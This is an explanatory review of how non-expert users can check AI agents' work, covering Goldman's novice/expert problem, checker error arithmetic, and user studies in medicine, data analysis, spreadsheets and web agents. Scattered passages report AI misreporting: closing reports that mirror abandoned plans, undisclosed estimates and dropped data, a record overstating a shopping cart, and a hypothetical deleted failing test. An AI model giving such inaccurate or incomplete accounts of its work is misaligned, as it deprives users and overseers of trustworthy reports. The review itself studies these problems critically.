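# How people who cannot read the evidence can check an AI agent's work

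## Why non-experts struggle to check an AI agent's work

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task in many steps. It writes and runs code, opens web pages, edits files, and uses what it finds to decide what to do next. People now give agents work that they could not do themselves and often could not judge. Here, a non-expert user is someone who can say what they want from the agent but cannot read the technical evidence that would show whether they got it.

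Suppose the owner of a bicycle repair shop asks an agent to build a website where customers can book repairs. An hour later, the agent reports that the site is ready. The site opens and looks good, and a trial booking appears in the calendar. The agent has also left behind a lot of technical material, which an experienced programmer would examine to find out whether the site is sound.

Most of the material an agent produces for checking is the diff, a line-by-line listing of what it added, removed or altered in each file. A programmer can see from the diff whether the site checks for a free slot before it saves a booking, or whether a stranger could download the customers' phone numbers. But even programmers find agents' diffs hard to read. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them. They compared agents' changes with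 the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repair tasks, and found that the agents' versions were consistently longer than necessary.

The action record is the log of the steps the agent took, with its notes, summaries and screenshots (researchers call it a trace). A programmer would read it to find out, for example, whether the agent read the payment company's instructions or guessed at them, or whether it deleted a test that kept failing. A test is a short program that runs one part of the site on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected result. "48 tests passed" is useful evidence to someone who has read the tests and knows what they leave out, though less so when the agent wrote both the code and the tests. Wang and colleagues point out that such tests are no longer independent evidence, because somebody still has to check that they capture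 what the user wanted. Occasionally the agent also supplies a proof that the program has some property on every possible input. A computer can check the steps of the proof, but an expert still has to judge whether the specification, the precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, matches what the owner had in mind.

The owner can read none of this. Wang and colleagues give a definition that makes the difficulty exact. They measure verifiability as

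V(H, C) = E[ A(s, y*) ]

where s is the judgment that a person H reaches about an output of agent C, y* is the correct judgment, A scores how well the two agree, and E averages over outputs. Verifiability on this definition belongs to a pair, a person together with an agent. The same booking site can be easy to verify for a programmer and close to impossible for the shop owner. They also cite a 2026 survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI tools and the most trouble reviewing the output. So the people with the most to gain from an agent may well be the worst placed to check it.

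### What the owner can do instead

There are roughly four substitutes for reading the evidence. One is to ask the agent for a plain-language account of what it did; Wang and colleagues favour visual previews and interactive summaries. The owner then depends on that account and cannot check it against the original evidence.

The owner can instead ignore the code and test the site by booking the same slot twice, cancelling a booking, or opening the page on an old phone. This takes patience more than technical knowledge, but it only reveals faults that show on the screen. A site can leak phone numbers while working normally for its customers, and apps made by people who do not read code have leaked data this way.

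The owner can also hand the job to a checker, meaning any person, program or AI model that passes or rejects an agent's work on the user's behalf, such as a freelance programmer, an automatic security scan or a second AI. Another option is to limit the damage an error can do. The agent can work on a copy of the site, the owner can keep backups, and a payment company can hold the card details. These measures don't show whether the site works, but they may be the better choice for a small shop.

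Three terms describe how these arrangements fail. False acceptance is accepting work that is wrong, and its rate is the share of wrong outputs that the user or checker accepts. Overreliance is following an AI's wrong output out of unearned trust. False reassurance is broader and covers any explanation, check or label that raises confidence in wrong work or displaces checks that would have caught the error. Displacing checks matters more than it may seem to, as a calculation below shows.

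### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Handing the check to somebody else raises an old question. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a person without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its modern form. He asks whether a novice can have good reason to believe one self-described expert over another when the two contradict each other. The novice has no opinions in the field, or none they would trust, and no time to become an expert. The shop owner is in this position when the agent reports that the site is secure and a second AI reports that it is not.

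The philosopher John Hardwig had earlier held that laypeople must rely on experts blindly, since they lack the experts' reasons. Goldman grants that novices lack those reasons but thinks the conclusion does not follow. Novices may have other reasons, which they can assess, for thinking that one expert's grounds are better than the other's. Goldman lists five places to look for them: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of further experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

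Experts' arguments help a novice less than one might hope. Much of any expert argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot determine. The novice also struggles to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, but can still use indirect evidence. If one expert answers every point the other makes, and the other never answers in return, the novice has some reason to think that the first knows more. Goldman adds that quick, smooth replies can mislead, because a well-coached witness gives them too. Such replies are presumably even weaker evidence when they come from language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

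Counting heads has a subtler flaw. Suppose that expert X believes a claim H and that Y agrees. In Bayesian terms, the two opinions together should shift the novice's odds on H by the factor

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the weight of X's opinion alone. If Y is just as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the right-hand bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's example is a guru with slavish followers, who are exactly as reliable as the guru but add nothing as further witnesses. For Y's agreement to count, the novice needs some reason to think that Y might have rejected the claim if X was mistaken, either because Y reached it independently or because Y examined X's reasons critically. Coady, in *When experts disagree*,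 replies that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. The arithmetic still holds wherever Y follows X regardless of the truth, and there is obvious reason to suspect this of an AI reviewer that shares a model with the agent or reads only the agent's own summary.

Credentials have the same problem, since Goldman treats them as another form of agreement among experts. An outsider can more easily find out about an expert's interests. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. A company that sells both an agent and the tool that checks it has a comparable interest, though the size of the effect in that case is unknown.

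Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice who cannot judge an expert's answers today can still use a track record, because some claims that only an expert can assess now can be checked by anyone later. Only an astronomer can now establish that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone in the street will be able to look up and check. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right has shown an expertise that novices can recognise without sharing. This helps the shop owner with some faults more than others. The owner will find out on the first busy Saturday whether the site double-books, but may never find out whether it leaks data, or may find out only once the harm is done. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so the record the owner has built up may belong to an earlier model.

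*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, doubts that the problem has a solution. It agrees with Goldman that trying to settle the question oneself is an unpromising way to choose between experts, but it also doubts that judging the experts' reliability dependably leads to better-justified beliefs. That seems too pessimistic for cases where outcomes come quickly and anyone can see them, but it is a fair warning about cases where outcomes are slow or hard to see.

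### What a passed check is worth

How much should the owner's mind be eased when a checker passes the site? Let p be the share of an agent's outputs that are wrong. The checker misses a share m of the wrong ones (this is its false acceptance rate) and rejects a share f of the right ones. What it passes is a mixture of pm wrong outputs and (1 − p)(1 − f) right ones, so the chance that a passed output is wrong is

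pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

If, for illustration, 20% of sites are faulty (p = 0.2), the checker misses half of the faulty ones (m = 0.5) and it wrongly rejects 5% of the sound ones (f = 0.05), then out of 1,000 sites, 200 are faulty and the checker passes 100 of them. It also passes 760 of the 800 sound sites. About 12% of the 860 sites it passes are therefore faulty.

The checker has lowered the risk from 20%, though probably by less than a user would assume from a green tick. Its mistakes about sound sites hardly affect the result, which would be 11% with f = 0. The agent's own error rate, p, matters a great deal. If the agent were wrong half the time, about 34% of what the same checker passed would be faulty. Someone who does not know p therefore cannot tell how much risk remains after a pass, and non-expert users seldom know it.

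Goldman's point about followers also applies to checkers. If a second checker has the same error rates and judges independently, 50 faulty sites and 722 sound ones pass both checks, and the risk that an approved site is faulty drops to about 6.5%. If the second checker only repeats the first one's verdicts, the risk stays at 12%, even though the owner sees two approvals.

Suppose that, without a checker, owners would each spend an afternoon trying out their site, and that this would find 60% of faulty sites. Of the 200 faulty sites, 80 would get through. If owners skip that afternoon because they see the checker's tick, 100 get through, since the checker catches only half of the faulty sites. The checker can therefore make things worse even when nobody misleads anyone.

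Owners who kept testing exactly as before would be better off with the checker. If the two sets of misses are independent, only 40 faulty sites get past both. But most people probably test a little less carefully once a check has come back clean. Let m be the share of faulty sites that the checker misses, u the share that owners miss without a checker, and u′ the share they miss when they know a checker has passed the work. Together, owner and checker miss a share m·u′, so the checker helps only if m·u′ is smaller than u. With m = 0.5 and u = 0.4, u′ has to stay below 0.8. Owners who used to catch 60% of faulty sites but catch fewer than 20% once reassured would do better without a checker.

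This model is crude. It makes the generous assumption of independence, when a fault that is hard for one party to find is often hard for the other. It also counts all faults alike, but a checker that finds data leaks no owner would notice may be worth using even if it misses more faults overall. Still, the model shows that the first quantity to find out is u, how well people judge an AI's output with only their own judgment and whatever they would normally use.

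### How people do unaided

Some of the clearest evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where members of the public put questions to chatbots and physicians can supply the correct answers for scoring people's judgments. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden and very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants imagined themselves in the scenario, chose an action and named the conditions they had in mind. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly internet search or their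 own knowledge.

When the models were given the whole scenario and asked directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The chatbot users did no better or worse than the control group at choosing an action, but they did worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. This looks rather like the displacement in the shop owner's case, with a tool with more knowledge replacing a habit that worked better.

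Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for the conditions the models had mentioned, which shows at what point the right answer was lost.

| A relevant condition appears… | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| when the model gets the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| in the model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| in the participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

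In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the relevant information, though in 7 of those 16 more came out later. Other failures came from the models. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

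Information was also lost between the conversation and the participant's final answer. On average, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, but in half of those cases or more it did not reach the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their selections were barely better than the models' suggestions. They had the right answer on the screen next to wrong ones and could not tell which was which. When asked to justify their choices, two participants seem to have relied on the model's manner, and one of them said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another used a better method, holding back some symptoms and later testing the model's suggestions against them.

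Later work has concentrated on what users tell the model. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a worried person's vague first message and the tidy case descriptions on which developers usually test models. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) tried to close this gap by having the model interview the user. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom-checking agent. One version let the user lead the conversation, and the other four sought more information before settling on a diagnosis. The four interviewing versions were on average about 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, judged against the diagnoses that participants later reported from their own clinicians. This is good evidence that interviewing users can reduce what is lost when they describe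 their symptoms, and that users don't need to know which details matter.

In the UK trial, roughly 26 percentage points of the drop shown in the table occurred before a relevant condition came up in conversation, and at least 34 occurred afterwards. This suggests that incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts was not the main cause, although Breda and colleagues attribute the drop largely to it. Their own study scored the agent's list of diagnoses but did not measure what users concluded from it, so it does not address the larger loss.

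The models in these studies are now old. The UK trial collected its data between August and October 2024, and the Fitbit study used Gemini 2.0 Flash. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether real users would benefit. Tests without people cannot answer that question. When the researchers replaced their participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but their scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) attributes part of the failure rate of consumer health chatbots, tested without users, to the format of the exam. The closest study to a repeat is a trial registered as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model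 Collaboration in China*. It enrolled 6,360 people, assigned them to the chatbot DeepSeek or to a search engine, and finished in July 2025, so it also predates the models of 2026. No full repeat with those models seems to have appeared.

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, published in NEJM AI in 2025), Shekar and colleagues had 300 people rate finished answers to medical questions, without conversing with the AI. Doctors had written some of the answers. An AI model from 2024 or earlier had written the others, some accurate and some not. Participants could not tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures. They also rated the inaccurate AI answers slightly higher than the doctors' on average. That difference was not statistically significant, but readers who could detect bad medical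 advice would have rated the inaccurate answers well below the doctors'.

A small study of newer chatbots, *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), found more mixed results. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated answers from several models. Laypeople trusted Gemini's answers more when physicians found them more accurate, but they found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. Ten lay raters, most of them in their twenties, are too few to support firm conclusions, but the ChatGPT result suggests that clarity may be a poor guide to quality.

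Expertise does not eliminate the problem. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians whose work included skin complaints made 736 paired decisions with help from a model that cited its source passages. The invitation did not mention that the model's answer or its citations were wrong on some of the questions. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also accepted some of the model's errors, even though they had the training to judge its answers and the passages to check them against.

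## Plain-language explanations of data analysis, tested on marketing staff

People reading a plain-language account of an AI's work can miss problems because the account is inaccurate, or because they don't recognize the problems even when it is accurate. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, made sure the accounts were accurate so that they could measure how well people judge them. They hid an AI's code from marketing and sales professionals, showed them a description of its methods and results, and asked them to list the shortcomings.

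Marketing staff make a good test group because they know what drives sales and act on data, but often have no analyst to help with everyday questions. Of the 26 professionals in the study, 18 said they already used tools like ChatGPT to analyse data daily or weekly.

### An easy test

The data covered 27 weeks of marketing and sales at a fictional TV company. Virk and Liu wrote eight tasks a manager might set, such as choosing a model to predict sales or explaining why sales jumped on certain dates. Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from 2024, wrote code for each task and revised it until it ran without crashing. It then described the work under the headings "Methods" and "Results". The researchers checked every description against the code and edited any that were inaccurate, incomplete or too technical.

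In the forecasting task, the AI compared two forecasting methods by fitting each to 80% of the data and testing it on the rest. It preferred the one with the lower mean squared error (the average of the squared gaps between predicted and actual sales), which came to about 133,936,095. The square root is about 11,600, so a typical forecast missed by roughly 11,600 in whatever unit the sales figures used. The description left out how much the company sells in a week, so readers could not tell whether that was good. A chief marketing officer objected that "we're just supposed to trust the results", but a marketing associate who read the same description saw no "obvious deficiencies".

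Participants had more help than they would get at work. Every task carried a highlighted note that the AI's "methods or results often have mistakes". The three best performers earned a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee, and everyone had to restate the AI's methods in their own words, which made it hard to skim. Virk and Liu also left out errors that only a reader of the code could see, such as a call to a function that does not exist. At work, a chatbot's description comes straight from the model, with no researcher to correct it. The test was harder than work in one respect, because participants were judging a company they did not know. Virk and Liu accept that people might notice more in their usual surroundings.

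### What the professionals missed

The ten people who took the first survey did not consistently find any of the flaws, and many flaws were noticed by only one person. Some of the flaws that all ten missed were safety-critical, which in this study means that overlooking them could lead to a bad decision.

Participants could follow at least some of the technical language, since about 72% of the flaws they raised involved data science. But they also missed many flaws that took no technical knowledge to spot. For example, when the task was to maximise sales, the AI considered only values within the range the company had already tried, so it could never recommend a bigger advertising budget than the company had already tried. None of the ten objected to this. Some of the objections participants did raise were mistaken. One participant, for instance, thought the AI should use more of the data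 for testing than for training.

Another task was to predict how much sales would rise above average if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI predicted sales only at $1,000, which cannot show which price is best. If buyers want a cheaper set, for instance, sales peak at $800 and the AI's figure understates the possible gain. Five of the ten participants noticed the error. It could be spotted from the page alone, because the question gave a price range and the description mentioned only one price.

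The task about sales peaks was harder in this respect. The AI tried to explain the peaks without considering holidays, and participants had to think of holidays themselves to catch the mistake. Most missed it, although holidays are basic knowledge in marketing. Virk and Liu do not class this flaw as safety-critical, which seems lenient, because a manager could credit a December peak to whichever advertising campaign was running at the time and pay for the same campaign in March.

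### Steps and alternatives

Virk and Liu thought people might have missed so much because the AI's decisions were hard to pick out of a paragraph, or because readers accepted a decision when they could not think of another. For a second survey, of 18 people, they broke the descriptions into separate steps. Each participant saw four tasks with the steps alone and four with two alternatives added under each step, so nine people judged each version of each task.

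The steps seemed to help with the price flaw, which 8 of 9 people found. When the description also listed alternatives, only 4 of 9 found it, about the same as the 5 of 10 in the first survey. These numbers are too small to support firm conclusions. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a difference at least as large as the one between 8 of 9 and 4 of 9 would occur about 13% of the time even if the alternatives had no effect. The comparison with the first survey is even less reliable, because the AI produced new responses for the second survey and the flaw may have been easier to see in them. The steps did not substantially improve detection of any other flaw.

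The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, including pricing and forecasting, people found more flaws when they weren't shown the alternatives. The alternatives on these tasks were technical. In the example that Virk and Liu publish, the step about mean squared error comes with a note on R-squared, the share of the variation in sales that a model accounts for. R-squared would have partly answered the chief marketing officer, but only a reader who understood both measures could see that. The flaws were simpler than the alternatives, and the extra reading may have distracted people from the flaws.

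On four other tasks, including the one about sales peaks, people who saw alternatives found the most flaws by a large margin. But the flaws they found had little to do with the alternatives they had seen. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing alternatives may have made people think harder in general, but they call the evidence early.

The study is small and covers a single field. Every description contained at least one flaw, so the results don't show how often people would reject a sound analysis. Some of the flaws are also debatable. For example, the AI did not add variables for the delayed effects of advertising, which an analyst might call a possible improvement rather than an error. The study also used Llama 3.1, which is far behind current models. A better model lowers the risk by making fewer errors, but it does not make people better at spotting them, and the errors that remain may well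 be harder to see.

### What the description leaves out

Participants noticed faulty steps more often than missing ones. For instance, when the AI added new variables to help predict sales, nobody named one that it should have added but didn't. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which deals with AI in legal work, offers an explanation. A lawyer can look up a made-up citation, but nothing in a draft points to a precedent it left out, so finding that precedent means doing the research again. Even an accurate description of a data analysis has the same weakness, because if the analysis ignored holidays, the description won't mention them.

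Human readers may not always be worse at catching omissions than stated errors, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewing clinical notes caught both about equally often. Physicians know what a note should contain, so they may check for each item as they read.

Fox and colleagues tested AI models that checked notes against transcripts of the consultations. When something had been added or altered, the models scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the correct version, where 0.5 is chance. When something was missing, they scored 0.50 to 0.63. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. A marketing manager could try something similar by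 writing down what might explain a sales peak before reading the AI's explanation. Neither study tested this with human readers, so whether it would work is a guess.

Explanations from current models still leave out choices that change the answer. In *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on database questions that can be calculated in two ways. One question asks for the average rental price per day of a set of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices of $3 and $1 gives $2, while dividing the average price by the average rental period gives $1.50. All four models used the first method. Two of their answers included a note that there was a choice, and one of those also included the other calculation.

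Across 204 such tests, the models pointed out the choice in only 38% to 70% of cases, even though the instructions asked them to state their assumptions. In 72% to 94% of the cases where a model didn't mention the choice, it got the other calculation right when asked for it directly. Xu and colleagues drew the types of choice from questions that models had struggled with before, so such omissions may be less common in everyday use. Still, the results show how much Virk and Liu helped their participants by completing the descriptions by hand.

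### Charts instead of prose

Some of Virk and Liu's participants wanted charts and concrete figures instead of descriptions of statistical methods. Professionals who can read code also tend to look at the results first. Of 18 data-visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* (2026), eight checked for results that looked wrong and five spot-checked a few values, while only two read through the AI's code. For *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty collected 527 accounts from researchers who program. About 53% described running the AI's code to see whether it worked, and 3% mentioned automated tests. The researchers' confidence in their checking was not reliably related to the checks they reported.

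In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with no training in data analysis or chart design used ChatGPT to explore data on films or cars. They tried to verify the data or calculations only three times in 60 sessions. Eight of them seemed to trust the charts because they looked clear, although the researchers judged 42 of the 178 charts hard or impossible to use. The participants wrote down at least 180 conclusions, of which 11 were factually wrong, and ten of those 11 came from poorly designed charts.

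Two participants got line charts of film budgets and earnings that looked almost identical but showed opposite trends. ChatGPT had plotted the yearly average for one and the yearly total for the other without telling them. Both calculations can be correct. If an industry makes 10 films at $40 million each in one year and 30 films at $30 million each in the next, the average budget falls while the total rises from $400 million to $900 million. A user could not tell from either chart which calculation had been used. Lee and colleagues gave the same opening requests to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and got charts with fewer design flaws, but Claude frequently dropped data points without disclosing it.

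A panel that shows the steps behind a number looks more promising. Law, Li and colleagues built one for data on visits to a shopping website (*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, 2026). Hovering over a percentage brings up, for example, a filter for mobile users, a filter for South Africa, and a chart of how many of those visitors reached the checkout. In one experiment, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated the accuracy of ten claims, four of them wrong, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

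| What participants saw with each claim | Average rating of correct claims | Average rating of wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| Code and its printed results | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| Panel of steps | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The interface marked each wrong claim and the conflicting evidence in red, so the panel's result for wrong claims shows that people heed a warning, but not whether they could find the errors themselves. One wrong claim was about shoppers aged 45 to 70, but the calculation covered all ages. Without the red marks, a user would have had to catch another error of omission by noticing that the panel had no age filter. The code had no such marks, and it still lowered people's ratings of wrong claims, although 16 of the 30 people who saw it had little or no coding experience. The comments and printed results probably helped them somewhat.

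### Checking inside the spreadsheet

Spreadsheets can show intermediate results without code. *Co-audit* (2023) describes ColDeco, a tool that splits an AI-written formula into helper columns, each with a plain-language description. If the formula builds people's initials from their names, one column might show the first and middle initials joined. A user can scan that column to check the result for someone with no middle name. Virk and Liu count ColDeco among the tools that help people diagnose errors, but note that such work has dealt with small, low-level tasks. Helper columns also cannot show a factor that the formula leaves out.

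People may not check formulas carefully even when they can see them. In the *TableTalk* (2025) user study, participants did very little to test the spreadsheets they built with an AI agent, and evaluators later found formula errors in those spreadsheets.

One response is to involve users before the agent does the work. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (Kumar, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), 24 spreadsheet users tried an agent that asks questions and proposes a plan before it edits the workbook. The users directly answered 88 of its 99 questions, but only 10 of the 24 made any change to its first plan. They seem to have found it easier to say what they wanted than to criticise a plan. They preferred this agent to one that started work at once, though the two produced similar workbooks. The tasks, such as planning a personal budget, had no single right answer, so the study does not show whether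 planning prevents errors.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Pista on tasks that did have right answers. Pista pauses after each step to explain what it did and show the formula and the cells involved. Sixteen people, most of them graduate students, used both Pista and a version without these features. With Pista, they explained the agent's work in more detail and trusted it more. An average of 2.12 problems were identified per session with Pista, including some flagged by the tool itself, compared with 1.75 with the other version. One participant said that, because they trusted Pista more, they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". The finished spreadsheets met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the other version.

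## Records of a web agent's actions, shown to its users

The evidence a web agent leaves behind is easier to read than code or formulas. An agent that orders a pizza or compares museum tickets visits the pages its user would have opened, and anyone can see what is in a shopping cart. But the part that matters is hard to find. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 records of web agents at work and counted about 12 steps per task on average, of which only about three were relevant to whether the answer was right. The rest included scrolling, failed clicks and abandoned searches.

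*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can find an agent's errors in a record of its actions, and whether a better display helps. Each study had 12 participants and used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent from Microsoft Research that operates a web browser.

### What the user sees

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a plan in numbered, everyday sentences before it acts. If someone asks it to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, one step might be to look for the charger on Amazon. The user can change the plan, perhaps because they know that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger, and the agent does not start until they accept it. Writing plans as small programs would have allowed more complicated ones, but the designers wanted users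 to be able to follow and edit them.

While the agent works, one half of the window lists each action in words, and the other half shows the live browser, which the user can take over at any time. When the agent finishes a step of the plan, the actions in that step collapse under a summary. Clicking on an action opens its saved screenshot. The agent stops and asks for approval before an action that can't be undone, such as a payment. At the end, the user can check the agent's final answer by expanding the steps or asking questions.

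### Three items in the record, two in the cart

Participants in the first study worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with AI agents, but none had used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once, and many said they would want to do other work while an agent was running. Some attempts ran out of time or hit technical faults. In the rest, the participant and agent together got the wrong result for 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and 10 of 12 calculations of what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

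In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the record, the agent had put three items in the cart. The participant read and believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. The record was the agent's own account, so the participant could have found the error by looking at the cart, but not by reading the record more carefully.

The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent could not find the child's price, so it estimated one. Only three people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. An error of $5 in a child's daily ticket changes the saving by $20 over four visits, but the final figure looks just as plausible. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent prompted them and the other because they happened to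 be watching at the right moment.

Many participants focused on the final answer or looked further only when something in it seemed wrong. A few had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### When the right answer moves

Wang and colleagues' definition of verifiability compares a person's judgment with the correct one, but in the first study there was often no fixed correct judgment. The three participants who noticed that the aquarium's prices vary by day each wanted a different calculation, using the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. Another participant got five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was "probably good enough". Several changed the task after seeing some results, for example by adding dishes after reading the menu.

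Users who knowingly accept a lower standard, such as five recipes out of six, are making a choice rather than an error. They can only make that choice if the display shows what the agent left out or assumed.

The agent's assumptions were also hard to predict, because they depended on how each website was built. It consistently treated the family as Washington residents on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which lists all its prices on one page, but as visitors from elsewhere on the aquarium's site, where residents have to tick a box. A user who had approved both plans in advance would have had no reason to expect this difference.

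### Flowcharts, citations and checklists

For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A citation summary was a short text justifying the answer, with clickable phrases. A specification summary was a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, followed by the agent's assumptions (for example, that a family buying museum membership would not bring guests). All three linked to marked-up screenshots, and the full record stayed available.

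Twelve employees of a large technology firm, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged finished answers to questions from AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks with known answers. They could also say they did not have enough information, which counted as correct when the researchers thought that response was fair.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
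|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

Each kind of summary came with its own three questions, so the questions may explain some of these differences. But participants' written comments help explain why the flowchart did badly. The most common reason they gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that they "could follow a similar process" themselves.

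A flowchart can reveal a missing step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children, which the task required. But a flowchart is a poor way to spot a step that the agent carried out badly. Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit. It opens a rental site, enters a city, filters for student housing and sorts by price. If it entered the wrong city, the flowchart may look the same. A process that appears sound adds no evidence if it is as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, for the same reason that a slavish follower's agreement adds none in Goldman's argument.

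The specification summary drew attention to the result instead. Participants liked the assumptions and used them to find errors, but some felt lost without the order of events. They also went back to the full record more often than with the other summaries.

An agent's closing report may make the process look tidier than it was. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with the logs of 5,115 coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. Some omission is unavoidable, since a complete report would be as long as the log. More worryingly, the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions. A user who checks whether the report sounds sensible may therefore be checking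 a plan the agent abandoned.

### Faster checking, more confidence in wrong answers

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the checklist into the full record. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Users could click on a requirement or an assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants, again from a large technology firm, judged four answers with this interface and four with a copy of the normal display. Half the answers in each set were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5, a leading model of 2025.

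The researchers reported the results as effect sizes, which here are the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a small correction for sample size. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

People who caught an error took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the normal display, an effect size of −0.65. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37 (effect size 0.18). Calculations from the paper's averages show that both extra correct judgments were about right answers, of which people rejected two with the normal display and none with the new one. With each display, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers and accepted 11, a false acceptance rate of 46%.

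Confidence changed more. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence on a seven-point scale was 3.6 with the normal display and 4.8 with the new interface, an effect size of 0.85. When they accepted a right answer, it was 5.0 with the normal display and 4.7 with the new interface. People using the normal display were less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, so their doubt was worth acting on, but this difference disappeared with the new interface.

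The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the user saw a falsely reassuring tick. A sensible-looking checklist could also persuade people, much as a sensible-looking process could. One participant went through the plan, requirements and assumptions, found that they all made sense, and concluded that the results were correct.

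These studies are better evidence of how people come to accept wrong answers than of how often they do, partly because the samples are small. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. The interval for speed (−1.54 to 0.12) includes zero. The interval for confidence in wrong answers (0.01 to 1.88) barely excludes zero, and it is based on 11 judgments per display, some probably from the same people. Many participants also redid the task in their own browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays.

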